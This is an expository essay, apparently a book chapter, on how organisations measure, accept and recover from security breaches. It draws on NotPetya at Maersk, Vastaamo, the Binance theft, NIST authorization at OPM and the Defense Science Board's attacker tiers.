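Google is already proposing a successor. Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports in *What is Beyond Zero?* that Google's security engineers expect attackers to use AI to take over privileged accounts and carry out attacks much faster. Faster attacks most weaken the measures that depend on a person reacting. The clinic's director probably won't read an alarm emailed at three in the morning until seven. The limit of fifty records an hour works however fast the gang is, as long as the gang can't get into the account that sets it.

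## How organisations survive and learn from breaches

Nobody knows what share of organisations attackers break into each year. Companies that investigate breaches count only the cases they hear about, not the organisations where nothing happened or nobody noticed. Surveys cover those organisations too, but tend to include failed attacks as well as breaches. In the British government's 2025 survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, but most of these had received phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or running harmful software. The survey counts a phishing email even if nobody fell for it.

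### How breaches begin and how long they last

The telecoms company Verizon publishes the largest regular collection of cases, the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The latest edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Stolen passwords and other login details were the most common entry point in earlier editions but fell to 13%.

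Part of that fall comes from how Verizon counts breaches. Passwork, which sells password managers, notes that the 13% covers only the first step of a breach, and that attackers misused credentials at some stage in 39% of cases. If the ransom gang exploited the clinic's booking page and then logged in with the contractor's saved password, Verizon would record an exploited vulnerability as the way in. The 31% also combines zero-days with flaws that already had patches, so the share that began with a known flaw must be lower.

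Mandiant found a similar share of exploits in its own cases. Where it could tell how the attacker got in, 32% of cases began with an exploit, 11% with phishing by telephone, 10% with access left over from an earlier break-in and 9% with stolen credentials (SecurityWeek; Help Net Security). IBM's annual study of breach costs instead ranks phishing first, for the fourth year running (Underhill, 2026, *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*).

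The samples differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. Verizon pools cases from police forces, incident responders and other contributors, so a country or industry with more contributors appears to have more breaches. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, mostly for clients who have noticed a problem and can pay for help. IBM's figures come from interviews about 602 breached organisations that each lost between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. The clinic's 40,000 records fall within that range, but the largest breaches don't. IBM also includes accidents, with human error causing 23% of the breaches in its sample and IT failures causing 22%.

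Kutscher reports that attackers in Mandiant's cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities. IBM's average is 247 days, but IBM counts until the organisation has contained the breach, whereas Mandiant counts only until detection. Ransom gangs also lower Mandiant's median, because they reveal themselves when they demand payment. Neither figure includes intruders who have not been found.

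IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million worldwide and $6.64 million in healthcare. A clinic with thirty staff could hardly pay that much, though its own breach would probably cost less than a hospital's. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Slow detection may explain some of that gap, but complicated breaches also take longer to clear up and cost more for other reasons.

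### Ways to undo the damage

A **backup** lets the clinic replace records that somebody has altered or locked. It has to be out of the attacker's reach and date from before the attacker arrived. If the gang spent 14 days inside before encrypting the server, Sunday's backup may contain the gang's own software. An older copy is more likely to be clean but lacks two weeks of appointments and test results. Security Point Break (2026) reports that ransom gangs now also attack the systems that check users' identities and the software that runs virtual servers, which Mandiant calls "recovery denial". Even an intact backup is hard to use if nobody can log in to restore it.

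**Reversible payments** work because a bank controls the record of who has how much money. If a thief uses a patient's card to buy a television, the patient disputes the charge, and the card's issuer can take the money back from the shop's bank, though the shop may still lose the television.

**Liability rules** determine who bears the loss when stolen money can't be recovered. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50, and the European Union normally sets a limit of €50 for unauthorised payments. The rest falls on banks and shops, which can spread the loss over many customers and do something to prevent further fraud. Anderson argued that liability has a large effect on prevention. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks grew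 careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security.

The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put card fraud at 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023, or about three cents in every €100. EU rules let the bank that issued a consumer credit card collect up to 0.3% of each purchase from the shop's bank, roughly ten times as much. Banks and shops can treat fraud at this low a rate as a running cost.

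**Key revocation** means declaring a stolen key invalid and issuing another. If a thief copies the key that proves the identity of the clinic's website, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate that vouches for it. This works only if the clinic requests the revocation and patients' browsers check for it. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw let attackers read secret keys from the memory of many web servers. Liang Zhang and colleagues found that, three weeks after the flaw was announced, site owners had replaced only 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked only 13%. Revocation also can't protect messages the thief has already read.

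After a clinic is breached, insurance can pay for rebuilding but can't restore patients' privacy. The insurer can afford to pay because most of its other customers make no claim that year. Outside incident responders similarly rely on few organisations needing them at once, since they can't help everyone at the same time. IBM found that organisations' own teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than outside providers, perhaps because organisations with such teams are better prepared to begin with. Police can also seize stolen money or arrest a thief, which victims can't do themselves.

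### Maersk and the server in Ghana

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya tested nearly all of these mechanisms at once. Russian military hackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes, and used it to install NotPetya on customers' computers. The program then spread by itself, both by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March and by using passwords it collected from the memory of infected machines. A password taken from one unpatched computer could therefore give it access to hundreds of patched ones. Paying the ransom it demanded didn't help, because its makers had built no working way to restore the files.

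The Danish company Maersk carried close to a fifth of the world's container trade. In a 2018 account of the attack for *Wired*, the journalist Andy Greenberg traced Maersk's infection to a single computer in Odessa, where a finance executive had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed. Staff in Copenhagen ran between offices telling people to unplug their machines, but disconnecting the whole network took more than two hours, and by then the damage was worldwide. At 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, gates stopped working and lorries queued for miles because nobody could look up what was in the containers.

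Maersk set up a recovery centre in Maidenhead and brought in the consulting firm Deloitte. Staff there soon found backups of most individual servers, between three and seven days old. But they couldn't find a backup of a **domain controller**, a server that stores the list of a network's users and controls what each may open. Without one, the other backups were of little use. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied their data to one another, so each served as a backup for the rest. This would have protected the data from a fire in any one office, but NotPetya wiped almost all of the controllers at once, just as one exploit would defeat the clinic's two identical servers.

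After calling offices around the world, the team found one surviving domain controller, in Ghana. A power cut had disconnected it before NotPetya arrived. The Ghana office's internet connection was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days, and none of its staff had a British visa. So one employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who carried it to London.

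Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. In the meantime, employees took bookings through personal email accounts and WhatsApp, and Snabe said volume fell by only 20%. Maersk estimated its loss at $250 million to $300 million, about 1% of that year's revenue. This excludes the losses of hauliers and of customers whose goods spoiled or arrived late. The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion.

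Greenberg also reports that some Maersk staff had warned about weak separation within the network before the attack. Managers had approved and budgeted for a security overhaul, but the senior IT staff responsible never carried it out because their bonuses didn't depend on it. After the attack, staff said, management approved almost every security measure they asked for.

The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for its losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, and its insurers refused to pay on the grounds that the attack was an act of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Lloyd's of London has since required its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, so those policies may not cover the damage from a similar attack.

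### When it pays to wait for the attacker

Leaving some flaws unfixed until somebody attacks can be sensible, even though Maersk's managers look negligent in hindsight and Greenberg's account suggests they were. Suppose the clinic's systems have ten possible weak points, each costing $4,000 to fix, and only one is worth attacking. The clinic doesn't know which one, and fixing all ten would cost $40,000. If the clinic waits, a thief reveals the weak point by stealing, say, $10,000, and the clinic then fixes it for $4,000, which brings the total cost to $14,000.

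The advantage of waiting shrinks when more of the weak points are worth attacking, because the thief moves to the next one after each repair. With three such points, waiting costs 3 × $14,000 = $42,000, slightly more than fixing everything at the start. If only one is worth attacking, waiting is cheaper only if the theft costs less than $36,000. If the first attack would close the clinic, the clinic would have no chance to use what it learned.

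Böhme and Moore (2010) generalise this in their iterated weakest-link model. A defender faces a list of threats and can pay to block any of them. The attacker knows exactly what each attack would cost and carries out the cheapest one still open if it is profitable. The defender can only estimate those costs, and so may be wrong about which link is weakest. The game repeats, and the defender can add protection after seeing what the attacker did.

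One numerical example has 25 threats. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each further one $1,000 more. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. If thieves gain what the defender loses, eleven of the attacks cost no more than they bring in. A defender who knew the costs exactly would block those eleven and never suffer an attack. The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can invest again in later rounds.

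| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences with one chance | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending | Initial defences with later chances | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Low (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

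When uncertainty is low, a defender who can respond later starts with fewer defences and suffers more than twice as many attacks as one who has only one chance to buy protection, but gets a better return because less of its money goes on threats that never materialise. When uncertainty is high, the defender with only one chance does best to buy no protection, since it would probably protect the wrong things, while the one who can respond later still finds it worthwhile to block seven threats at the start.

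British banks lost money each time criminals changed how they committed card fraud, but never so much that the banks couldn't respond to the next change. When the banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as they had hoped. But criminals kept cloning British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose far more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began giving customers devices that checked PINs for online transactions.

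The defender in Böhme and Moore's model can also survive repeated losses. The asset is worth $1 million and earns 5% a round, or $50,000, so a defender who loses $25,000 in every round still makes money. The model leaves out losses to other people, and Böhme and Moore note that governments may need to step in where a firm's sensible gamble endangers others. In the NotPetya attack, for example, weak security at a small Ukrainian software company ended up stopping lorries in New Jersey.

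### Losses that stay lost

Patients can't recover a leaked secret the way they can recover missing money. In November 2018 an intruder copied a database of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. Almost two years later, an extortionist demanded a ransom from the company and began publishing therapists' notes, then wrote to patients asking each for a few hundred euros. Backups were no help because Vastaamo still had all its records, and the company went bankrupt in 2021. Encrypting the database under a key the intruder couldn't reach might have prevented the disclosure, but IBM found that 53% of breached organisations in its 2026 study had left sensitive data unencrypted.

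Stolen money can also be hard to recover if nobody controls the ledger. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, within minutes. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance says the attackers spent months getting in. They used a tampered download for software developers, a fake recruitment process and Binance's own AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that control customers' coins.

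Unlike bitcoin and ether, stablecoins have a central issuer that can block transfers. The issuer is a company that promises to redeem the coins, usually for dollars. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that the issuer Tether froze stolen coins 37 minutes after they arrived on one network, and that its rival Circle blocked $823 million before the thieves could convert it. The thieves had automated their transfers, moving the money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

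Three weeks after the theft, authorities and companies had frozen or seized $2.85 billion. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the thieves. It puts the whole theft at $6.43 billion, so about $1.2 billion had moved elsewhere. Freezing the coins doesn't return them. Circle can stop anyone from moving the coins at a blocked address but can't move them itself, so it has offered to issue replacements once a court orders it. Marquez (2026) adds in *Binance Hack* that US prosecutors are asking the court to award $1.1 billion of these coins to the US government, and that nobody has yet decided how much Binance will get.

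Binance's customers fared well after the theft. The exchange already held enough of the same currencies to cover 90% of what was missing, reopened for withdrawals on 1 November and had replaced everything by the 13th. It may have been less certain than it would have liked when it reopened, because the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces. The day before reopening, chief executive Richard Teng was still working out how they had got in. The company had first blamed one engineer's laptop and then discovered "additional points of breach". Its reserves could not undo the harm to people other than its customers. In a LinkedIn post that Greig quotes, Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, wrote that North Korea spends stolen money on weapons of mass destruction.

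### Four conditions for a tolerable failure

To survive a breach, the victim must be able to bear the loss. It helps if the loss can be reversed, but this isn't essential. Binance survived without getting its coins back, and Maersk survived without recovering its lost business, because both had enough money to absorb the damage. Vastaamo didn't, and its patients had nothing to offset their loss of privacy.

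**Defenders can learn from a breach only if someone notices it.** In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender learns which link is weakest by seeing the attack. Card fraud shows up on a statement the customer has reason to read, but a copied database looks the same as it did before. While the theft goes unnoticed, the attacker can keep using the same weakness, and the defender has no reason to fix it.

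**Victims need a clean base to rebuild from**, meaning something that survived without being altered by the attacker. Maersk had the server in Ghana and employees who could take bookings without their usual computers. A company that restores everything from a backup containing the intruder's software pays for a recovery without removing the intruder.

The defender also needs enough time and control to change something before the next attack, and may lack them even when the loss so far is small. For example, an intruder who still holds an administrator's account can undo each repair the clinic makes.

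All four conditions are easier to meet after an accident than after an attack, because an attacker can delete the logs so that nobody notices the breach, destroy the clean copies and lock out the administrators. Ransom gangs already do some of this to make victims pay. Meeting the conditions today is therefore weaker evidence of safety against an attacker who has planned to disrupt the recovery than against an accident.

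An industry can learn from failures that destroy individual companies, provided most of the others survive each one. Vastaamo went bankrupt, but other clinics could read about its breach and encrypt their notes. elspood expects that nobody would recover from an unaligned superintelligence, which would mean that no organisation could learn from the failure and try again.

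## How residual risk is measured and formally accepted

An organisation has to judge beforehand whether it could survive a breach, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The clinic's director might settle this in an afternoon with the IT contractor. US federal agencies must do it in writing, and a named official must sign.

### From a list of weaknesses to a signature

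An **authorization to operate** is a senior official's signed decision to run a system and accept its residual risk. Agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a 2018 guide with seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

Suppose a federal agency ran the clinic. It would first assign roles and state how much risk it tolerates. It would then rate the potential harm from losing the records as low, moderate or high, choose protections from NIST's catalogue to match, and install them. An independent assessor would then test whether the protections worked.

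Say the assessor finds three weaknesses. The booking page's search box can still leak the patient table, staff log in from home without a second factor, and the X-ray machine runs software its maker no longer patches. The office manager, who is responsible for the system, may add a written rebuttal but may not change the findings. She sends the **authorizing official** a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessor's report, a summary, and a **plan of action and milestones**, which is a repair schedule with tasks, resources and dates.

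The official refuses to open the website until the contractor repairs the search box, and sets a deadline of 31 March for the second factor. She accepts the X-ray machine as it is, because a new one would cost $200,000 and the old one sits on its own part of the network. NIST doesn't require the repair schedule to list a weakness that the official has accepted. The weakness stays in the assessor's report, and staff are supposed to watch for changes in the risk, but anyone who read only the schedule wouldn't learn about the X-ray machine.

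Only the authorizing official can accept the risk. She can't delegate that decision, and she can't also be the system's owner. NIST tells her to weigh possible harm to the agency, "individuals, other organizations, or the Nation" against the agency's need for the system. It also says that some residual risk remains whatever she does, so nobody could follow both the framework and the strong reading of the worst-case standard. If she refuses to accept the risk, the system can't start operating, or has to stop if it is already running.

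The official's approval comes with conditions and normally an expiry date. NIST also allows **ongoing authorization**, which has no expiry date, if the agency has completed one full review and monitors its protections well enough to keep her informed. She then reviews new evidence at set intervals, and immediately after events the agency has defined in advance. She can withdraw her approval if the agency breaks the conditions or lets the monitoring lapse.

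### Faster versions of the same decision

Many agencies use the same cloud services, so the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses each service once for the whole government. FedRAMP certifies only the service, so an official at each agency still accepts the risk of using it with that agency's data and settings.

The older route to FedRAMP certification, Rev5, relied heavily on written descriptions of a provider's protections. The new one, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on measurements that a computer can check and repeat. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer just a pilot. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the first full certification at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, went to the AI search company Perplexity. By 3 November, seven products had the entry-level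 Class A, about 26 had pilot certificates at Classes B and C, and nearly 100 more had started the process. None had a 20x certificate at Class D, the old "high" level, for which FedRAMP (2026) proposed pilot requirements in October. FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by the end of 2028.

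According to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response*, new rules on finding and repairing vulnerabilities apply to certified providers from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March. The security vendor InfusionPoints (2026) says the rules accompany a directive from the US cybersecurity agency that gives civilian agencies as little as three days to repair some flaws. Moody's found a median repair time of 87 days for flaws already under attack, so many organisations would have to work about thirty times faster to meet a three-day deadline. FedRAMP warns that an agency that doesn't monitor its cloud services must accept the risk of not doing so.

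The Pentagon is also changing its procedure. On 24 September 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the defence department had just begun to call itself, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases, which are design, build, test, onboard and operations. *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO), places NIST's seven steps beside these phases, with "authorize" next to "onboard". ExecutiveGov lists "continuous monitoring and ATO" (authorization to operate) among the framework's ten principles. On paper, then, the Pentagon has kept the authorization decision but wants it made faster and with more current information.

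### Turning a rating into dollars

The clinic's director can't decide from a rating of "moderate" whether to spend $20,000 or $200,000. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or **FAIR**, estimates risk in money. Jack Jones developed it while he was security chief of the American insurer Nationwide. The method multiplies how often a loss occurs by how large the loss is, and breaks each into parts that people may find easier to estimate.

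Suppose the clinic expects two serious ransomware attempts a year and thinks each has a 5% chance of success. It would then expect 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years on average. Each would cause direct losses, such as idle staff and new equipment, and sometimes secondary losses from other people's reactions, such as fines, lawsuits and departing patients. The director is 90% sure that the total for one attack would be between $50,000 and $2 million.

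A computer then simulates 10,000 years. For each year, it draws a random number of successful attacks, draws a cost for each attack, and adds up the costs. If costs follow a lognormal curve, with many modest losses and a few huge ones, the average annual loss is about $59,000. But the clinic loses nothing in roughly 9,050 of the simulated years, and more than $1 million in about 160.

Two risks with the same average annual loss can differ greatly in severity. A loss of $100,000 every year and a loss of $100 million once in 1,000 years both average $100,000 a year. An owner can budget for the first. The second has a 99% chance of not happening in a given decade, but it would ruin most businesses if it did. FAIR users therefore usually show a curve with the chance of exceeding each size of loss, and the official should ask for this curve before she signs.

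### How much protection is worth buying

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, asked how much an organisation should spend to protect an asset. In their model, *v* is the chance of a breach with no additional spending, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *z* is the amount spent. One of the curves they studied makes the chance of a breach *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how effective the spending is. The organisation wants the lowest total cost:

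total cost = *vL*/(*az* + 1) + *z*

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens when *avL*/(*az* + 1)² = 1, so the best amount to spend is

*z*\* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

If *v* = 0.5, *L* = $1 million and *a* = 0.00001, then *avL* = 5 and the best amount to spend is (√5 − 1)/0.00001, or about $124,000.

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total cost |
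|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $333,000 | $383,000 |
| $124,000 | 22% | $224,000 | $347,000 |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | $125,000 | $425,000 |

The best choice leaves about $224,000 of expected loss and a more than one in five chance of a breach. If the expected loss before any spending were below $100,000, the organisation should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

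Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two families of curves they studied, the best amount to spend, *z*\*, is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. Later researchers, among them Marc Lelarge, extended this to every curve on which each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The proof uses *h*, the share of the remaining risk that the last worthwhile dollar removes. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the remaining expected loss is at most *vL*·*e*^(−*hz*\*). The last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, so *h* times the remaining loss equals 1. Multiplying both sides by *z*\* gives *z*\* ≤ *vL* × (*hz*\*)*e*^(−*hz*\*), and *xe*^(−*x*) is never greater than 1/*e*.

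The limit can fail when later dollars reduce risk as much as earlier ones, or more. Suppose the only real fix costs $490,000, and each dollar spent on it removes an equal share of the risk until none is left. If the expected loss is $500,000, the organisation should buy the whole fix, spending 98% of the expected loss. In 2006 Jan Willemson disproved Gordon and Loeb's conjecture that 1/*e* might be a universal limit, with an example in which the best spend reaches half of the expected loss. By relaxing their conditions slightly, he also found examples close to 100%. Replacing an unsafe programming language may be such a fix, since a half-finished replacement can leave the flaw that attackers use.

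A bigger practical problem is that hardly anyone knows the shape of their own curve. In Gordon and Loeb's second family, the chance of a breach is *v*^(*az* + 1). With the same three numbers, the best amount to spend is then about $179,000 instead of $124,000. For an asset with a 95% chance of a breach, the best amount is zero because protection would cost too much, whereas under the first curve it increases with *v*. The model also treats attackers' behavior as fixed, though real attackers change their targets and methods as costs change.

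### How good the estimates are

The clinic's average of $59,000 a year depends heavily on the top of the director's range, which is the part she knows least about. If she raises it from $2 million to $5 million and changes nothing else, the average more than doubles, to about $133,000. Thirty years without a disaster wouldn't help her much, because even if the chance of a disaster were 9% each year, there would be about a 6% chance of having none in thirty years.

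Data on losses have the same problem. In a 2016 study of thousands of American cyber incidents, Sasha Romanosky found that the median data breach cost about $170,000, while a few enormous cases raised the average to nearly $6 million. Surveys can be worse, because researchers scale up false answers along with true ones. Florêncio and Herley pointed out that if one person in a survey of 1,000 falsely reports losing $50,000, scaling the results to 200 million adults adds $10 billion to the national total.

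Experts don't reliably agree with one another, or with their own earlier ratings, about how severe a vulnerability is. They usually rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns answers to questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 196 of its users to rate common flaws and found inconsistent answers to several of the questions. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again later, 68% gave different severity ratings. The scores also predict attacks poorly. Allodi and Massacci found in 2014 that fixing flaws just because they had high scores reduced risk no more than fixing flaws picked at random, though checking whether criminals were selling an exploit helped a lot.

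Hannes Holm and colleagues checked the estimates of 271 people in four cybersecurity surveys against known answers. Those who agreed with their peers tended to be more accurate, but experience and self-declared expertise were poor guides to accuracy, which makes it harder for an official to choose whom to believe. Training people to give ranges that reflect their uncertainty seems to help on general-knowledge questions, but there is much less evidence that it helps predict break-ins. FAIR requires people to state each guess separately so that others can challenge it, and this may be more useful than the final figure.

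In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Herley begins with a point NIST also makes, that observation can reveal insecurity but not security. He concludes that nobody can refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security. If the clinic skips the measure and has no breach for five years, the measure's advocates can answer that the clinic was lucky or that the attack is still to come. Organisations therefore find it easier to add rules than to drop them.

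For many years, organisations made staff change their passwords every few months. Researchers at the University of North Carolina tested the benefit of this rule in 2010, using old passwords from closed accounts. Given someone's previous password, they could find the next one within seconds for about 41% of accounts, because people made small, predictable changes. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017. The researchers refuted the narrow claim that a new password stops someone who has the old one, but they could not have refuted the broader claim that an organisation without the rule is insecure.

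Herley's argument is strongest against claims that mention no attacker, rate or time limit. More specific claims can be checked. A proof can show that an attack in a stated class is impossible, and Microsoft could compare accounts with and without a second factor. An authorizing official can also check her forecasts if she oversees enough systems. If 50 systems each have a 10% annual chance of a breach, she should expect about five breaches a year. If three years pass with none, either the forecasts were much too high or the agency is failing to notice its breaches. With only one system, she learns little from a year without a breach, which is likely whether the true risk is 1% or 10%.

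### When the authorization lapses

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency, and in 2014 it also handled most federal background checks. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (November 2014) found that 11 of the 21 systems due for a new authorization that year were running without one. These 11 made up 23% of OPM's 47 major systems, but two of them hosted over 65% of the systems that OPM ran itself. Another two belonged to the office in charge of background checks, and one belonged to the inspector general.

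The auditors thought a main reason for the delays was that nobody faced consequences when an authorization lapsed. They recommended that OPM consider shutting such systems down. OPM's technology office replied that its staff would keep authorizations current and make sure there were "no interruptions to OPM's mission and operations". Most systems also had repairs more than 120 days overdue. OPM had no complete list of its servers and databases and had not fully documented which of their weaknesses it had accepted, so whoever signed for those systems could not have known the full risk they were accepting.

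Esser (2015), of the inspector general's office, told Congress that auditors had already found incomplete and poor-quality authorization packages in 2010. The packages had improved enough by 2012 for the auditors to drop the finding, but the problem later returned.

In June 2015 OPM began to disclose that intruders, whom American officials linked to China, had copied its records. They took background-check data on 21.5 million people, including their debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts, as well as 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. A House committee later concluded that they took the background files in July and August 2014, so the November audit came too late to prevent the theft. The intruders used a contractor's stolen login, and the auditors had noted that OPM did not require a second factor.

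Signed authorizations would not necessarily have kept the intruders out. FedScoop's *Audit* quotes a later report in which the inspector general concedes that a system without a valid authorization is not necessarily insecure, though it is much more likely to contain undiscovered flaws. A careful review might have led OPM to add the second factor sooner, or to put it in a repair schedule and leave it there for 120 days.

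OPM's response to the breach is stronger evidence that the process had become paperwork. In April 2015, the month OPM discovered the theft of personnel records, its chief information officer extended every authorization that had expired or would expire through September 2016, according to an audit quoted by beSpacific. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) did not treat the extension as a substitute for a review and counted up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization. OPM then held an "authorization sprint" to catch up, but the assessors lacked enough accurate information "to make valid risk-based decisions", according to the inspector general's findings in GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017).

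An official can refuse to sign off on a system only if her agency can manage without it. Shutting down OPM's main systems would have disrupted background checks and personnel services across the government. If nobody is willing to shut a system down, the agency has accepted its risk by default before the official signs.

### People who bear the risk without signing

Gordon and Loeb's *L* covers only the organisation's own loss. Suppose the breach in the worked example would also cost patients $4 million. The clinic would still do best for itself by spending $124,000, leaving patients with an expected loss of about $894,000 that does not appear in its accounts. If the clinic had to pay for the patients' losses too, *L* would be $5 million and it would spend $400,000, which would cut the chance of a breach from 22% to 10%.

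Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A company worth $10 million can't lose more than that. If it faces the $100 million loss that comes once in 1,000 years, its owners lose an average of $10,000 a year, and the other $90,000 falls on customers, creditors and anyone else the company can't repay. Vastaamo's patients bore losses that the company couldn't repay.

NIST's framework goes further than these models because the official has to consider harm to outsiders, but she doesn't have to ask them or pay them. Someone else may also have decided to leave the flaw in place, such as a cloud provider. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) advises agencies to review vulnerabilities a provider has accepted mainly when the possible impact on the agency is above a set level. When the agency's official then accepts the service, a member of the public whose file is stored there bears the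 risk without knowing about either decision. AI developers' risk reports raise the same issue on a larger scale, since a developer accepts the risk and people who never use its product may bear it.

OPM's director resigned in July 2015. Most of the people in the files had been applying for jobs or security clearances, and could not have been hired without providing their details. The government gave them credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance. In 2022, OPM and a contractor settled a lawsuit over the breach for $63 million, about $3 for each person affected, but only people who could show a financial loss were eligible for payment.

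## What governments concede about the strongest state attackers

The intruders who copied OPM's files used a contractor's stolen login, although American officials linked them to China, which could have used far more elaborate methods. A powerful attacker has good reason to start with a simple method, because each use of a rare one risks revealing it. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, considered what a state could do with its best methods. After 18 months of work, the board concluded that the United States could not fully defend its military systems against such an attack.

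### Six tiers of attacker

The Board sorted attackers into six tiers by skill and resources.

| Tier | What the attackers can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Use attacks that other people wrote | A harmful email from a stranger |
| II | Write their own tools for publicly known flaws | A harmful email that seems to come from a colleague |
| III | Discover unknown flaws | Thieves who steal company data to sell |
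| IV | Do the same in large, well-funded teams | Flame, a spying program disclosed in 2012 |
| V | Create flaws by altering products before delivery | A modified chip |
| VI | Combine all this with spies, bribery, blackmail and military force, in many operations at once | The Soviet typewriter operation described below |

Attackers in Tiers I to IV use flaws that already exist. In principle a defender could stop them by finding every flaw first, as Brian tries to do in Anderson's model. Attackers in Tiers V and VI can also create flaws in a system that is otherwise well protected. A **top-tier state attacker** is one of the few national services able to spend years and billions of dollars creating such flaws. The Board gave the United States, China and Russia as examples.

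The Pentagon was struggling against much weaker opponents. Small teams of its own testers, using tools that anyone could download, disrupted military exercises so badly that the organisers typically had to start again without the cyberattack. The Board thought that good practice could stop attackers in Tiers I and II, so part of the Pentagon's weakness was neglect. But it found that even a diligent defender would fail against Tiers V and VI.

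### The typewriters in Moscow

The Board's main example was a Soviet operation the Americans called Gunman. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen altered IBM Selectric typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Soviet agents, who had free access to the equipment at customs, had replaced a support bar inside each machine with one that looked identical but contained electronics. The electronics transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby Soviet listening post, in short bursts to evade American detection equipment, and used parts of the typewriter as an antenna.

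The Soviets had hidden so many microphones in American buildings that US security staff assumed the Soviets used only microphones. The staff learned of the operation from an allied intelligence service that had suffered a similar attack. Even with that tip and about 25 NSA engineers working six days a week, recovering the machines and finding the change took several months. When an X-ray showed something odd, the engineers debated whether the Soviets had put it there or IBM had added memory circuits.

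Encrypting the embassy's messages wouldn't have helped, because the bar recorded the text as the typist wrote it. A modern version would be harder to find. The Board describes a substitute chip that passes every test and behaves normally until something triggers it, such as a particular set of coordinates. By 2013 a complex chip had more than two billion transistors, too many for anyone to check completely.

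### Substitutes for defence

The Board found no way to reduce the threat, the vulnerabilities or the consequences to zero. It advised the Pentagon to aim for "good enough" protection on most systems and to deter top-tier attackers by threatening to punish them.

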